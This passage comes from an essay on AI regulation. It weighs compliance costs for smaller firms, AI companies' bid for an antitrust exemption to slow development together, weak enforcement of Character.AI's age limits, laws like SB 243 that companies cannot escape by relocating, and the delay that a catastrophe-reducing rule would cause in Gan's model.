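Large companies can benefit from rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. A basic audit of a frontier developer might cost $300,000. That is negligible for OpenAI, but it is 0.6 per cent of Larkline's yearly income and could bankrupt a smaller rival. Legislators can exempt small companies, as the Kill Switch Act does for those earning less than $500 million from a covered system. But a similar exemption in a chatbot law would also exempt Larkline, which has a million users and earns $48 million a year.

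Companies' own proposals to slow down raise the same suspicion. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. "Moat-digging" means making it harder for others to compete with a business. An agreement among rivals can do that, but Gan's model recommends roughly such an agreement. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more safety work together than the debate suggests. Regulators could reduce the danger to competition by limiting the pace of development themselves and leaving prices to the market.

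A rule can also fail because nobody enforces it well. Age limits work only if a company knows how old its users are, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that Character.AI's plans for checking ages raised questions from the start. A 15-year-old who passes as an adult may be worse off than before, because they would presumably also lose the protections meant for teenagers. Stricter checks would catch more of these teenagers, but would require everyone else to give more personal information to a company that some users have reason to distrust.

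Some activities can escape a law by moving elsewhere more easily than others. A chatbot company can't escape SB 243 by leaving California, since the law protects users there wherever the company is based, and the European rules work similarly. Teenagers can switch to another chatbot more easily than companies can avoid these laws. If Character.AI turns them away and a less careful rival accepts them, the ban may have helped Character.AI's legal position more than the teenagers. Research on the most capable models is the hardest to restrict, because a US ban wouldn't bind developers in China, and a country that stopped first would have to trust or verify that others were stopping too.

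Finally, strong measures can take away something people value. Jain welcomed Character.AI's ban but worried about its sudden effect on young people who depended on the characters. The trade-off is much larger for advanced AI. In Gan's main scenario, the common rule that cuts the probability of catastrophe to 6 per cent also stretches the last stage of development from 18 months to 69. If AI that surpasses human scientists would cure diseases, some people it could have saved would die during those four extra years. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could reasonably refuse that delay, but refusing it would be hard to justify if Gan's 75 per cent probability of catastrophe is right.
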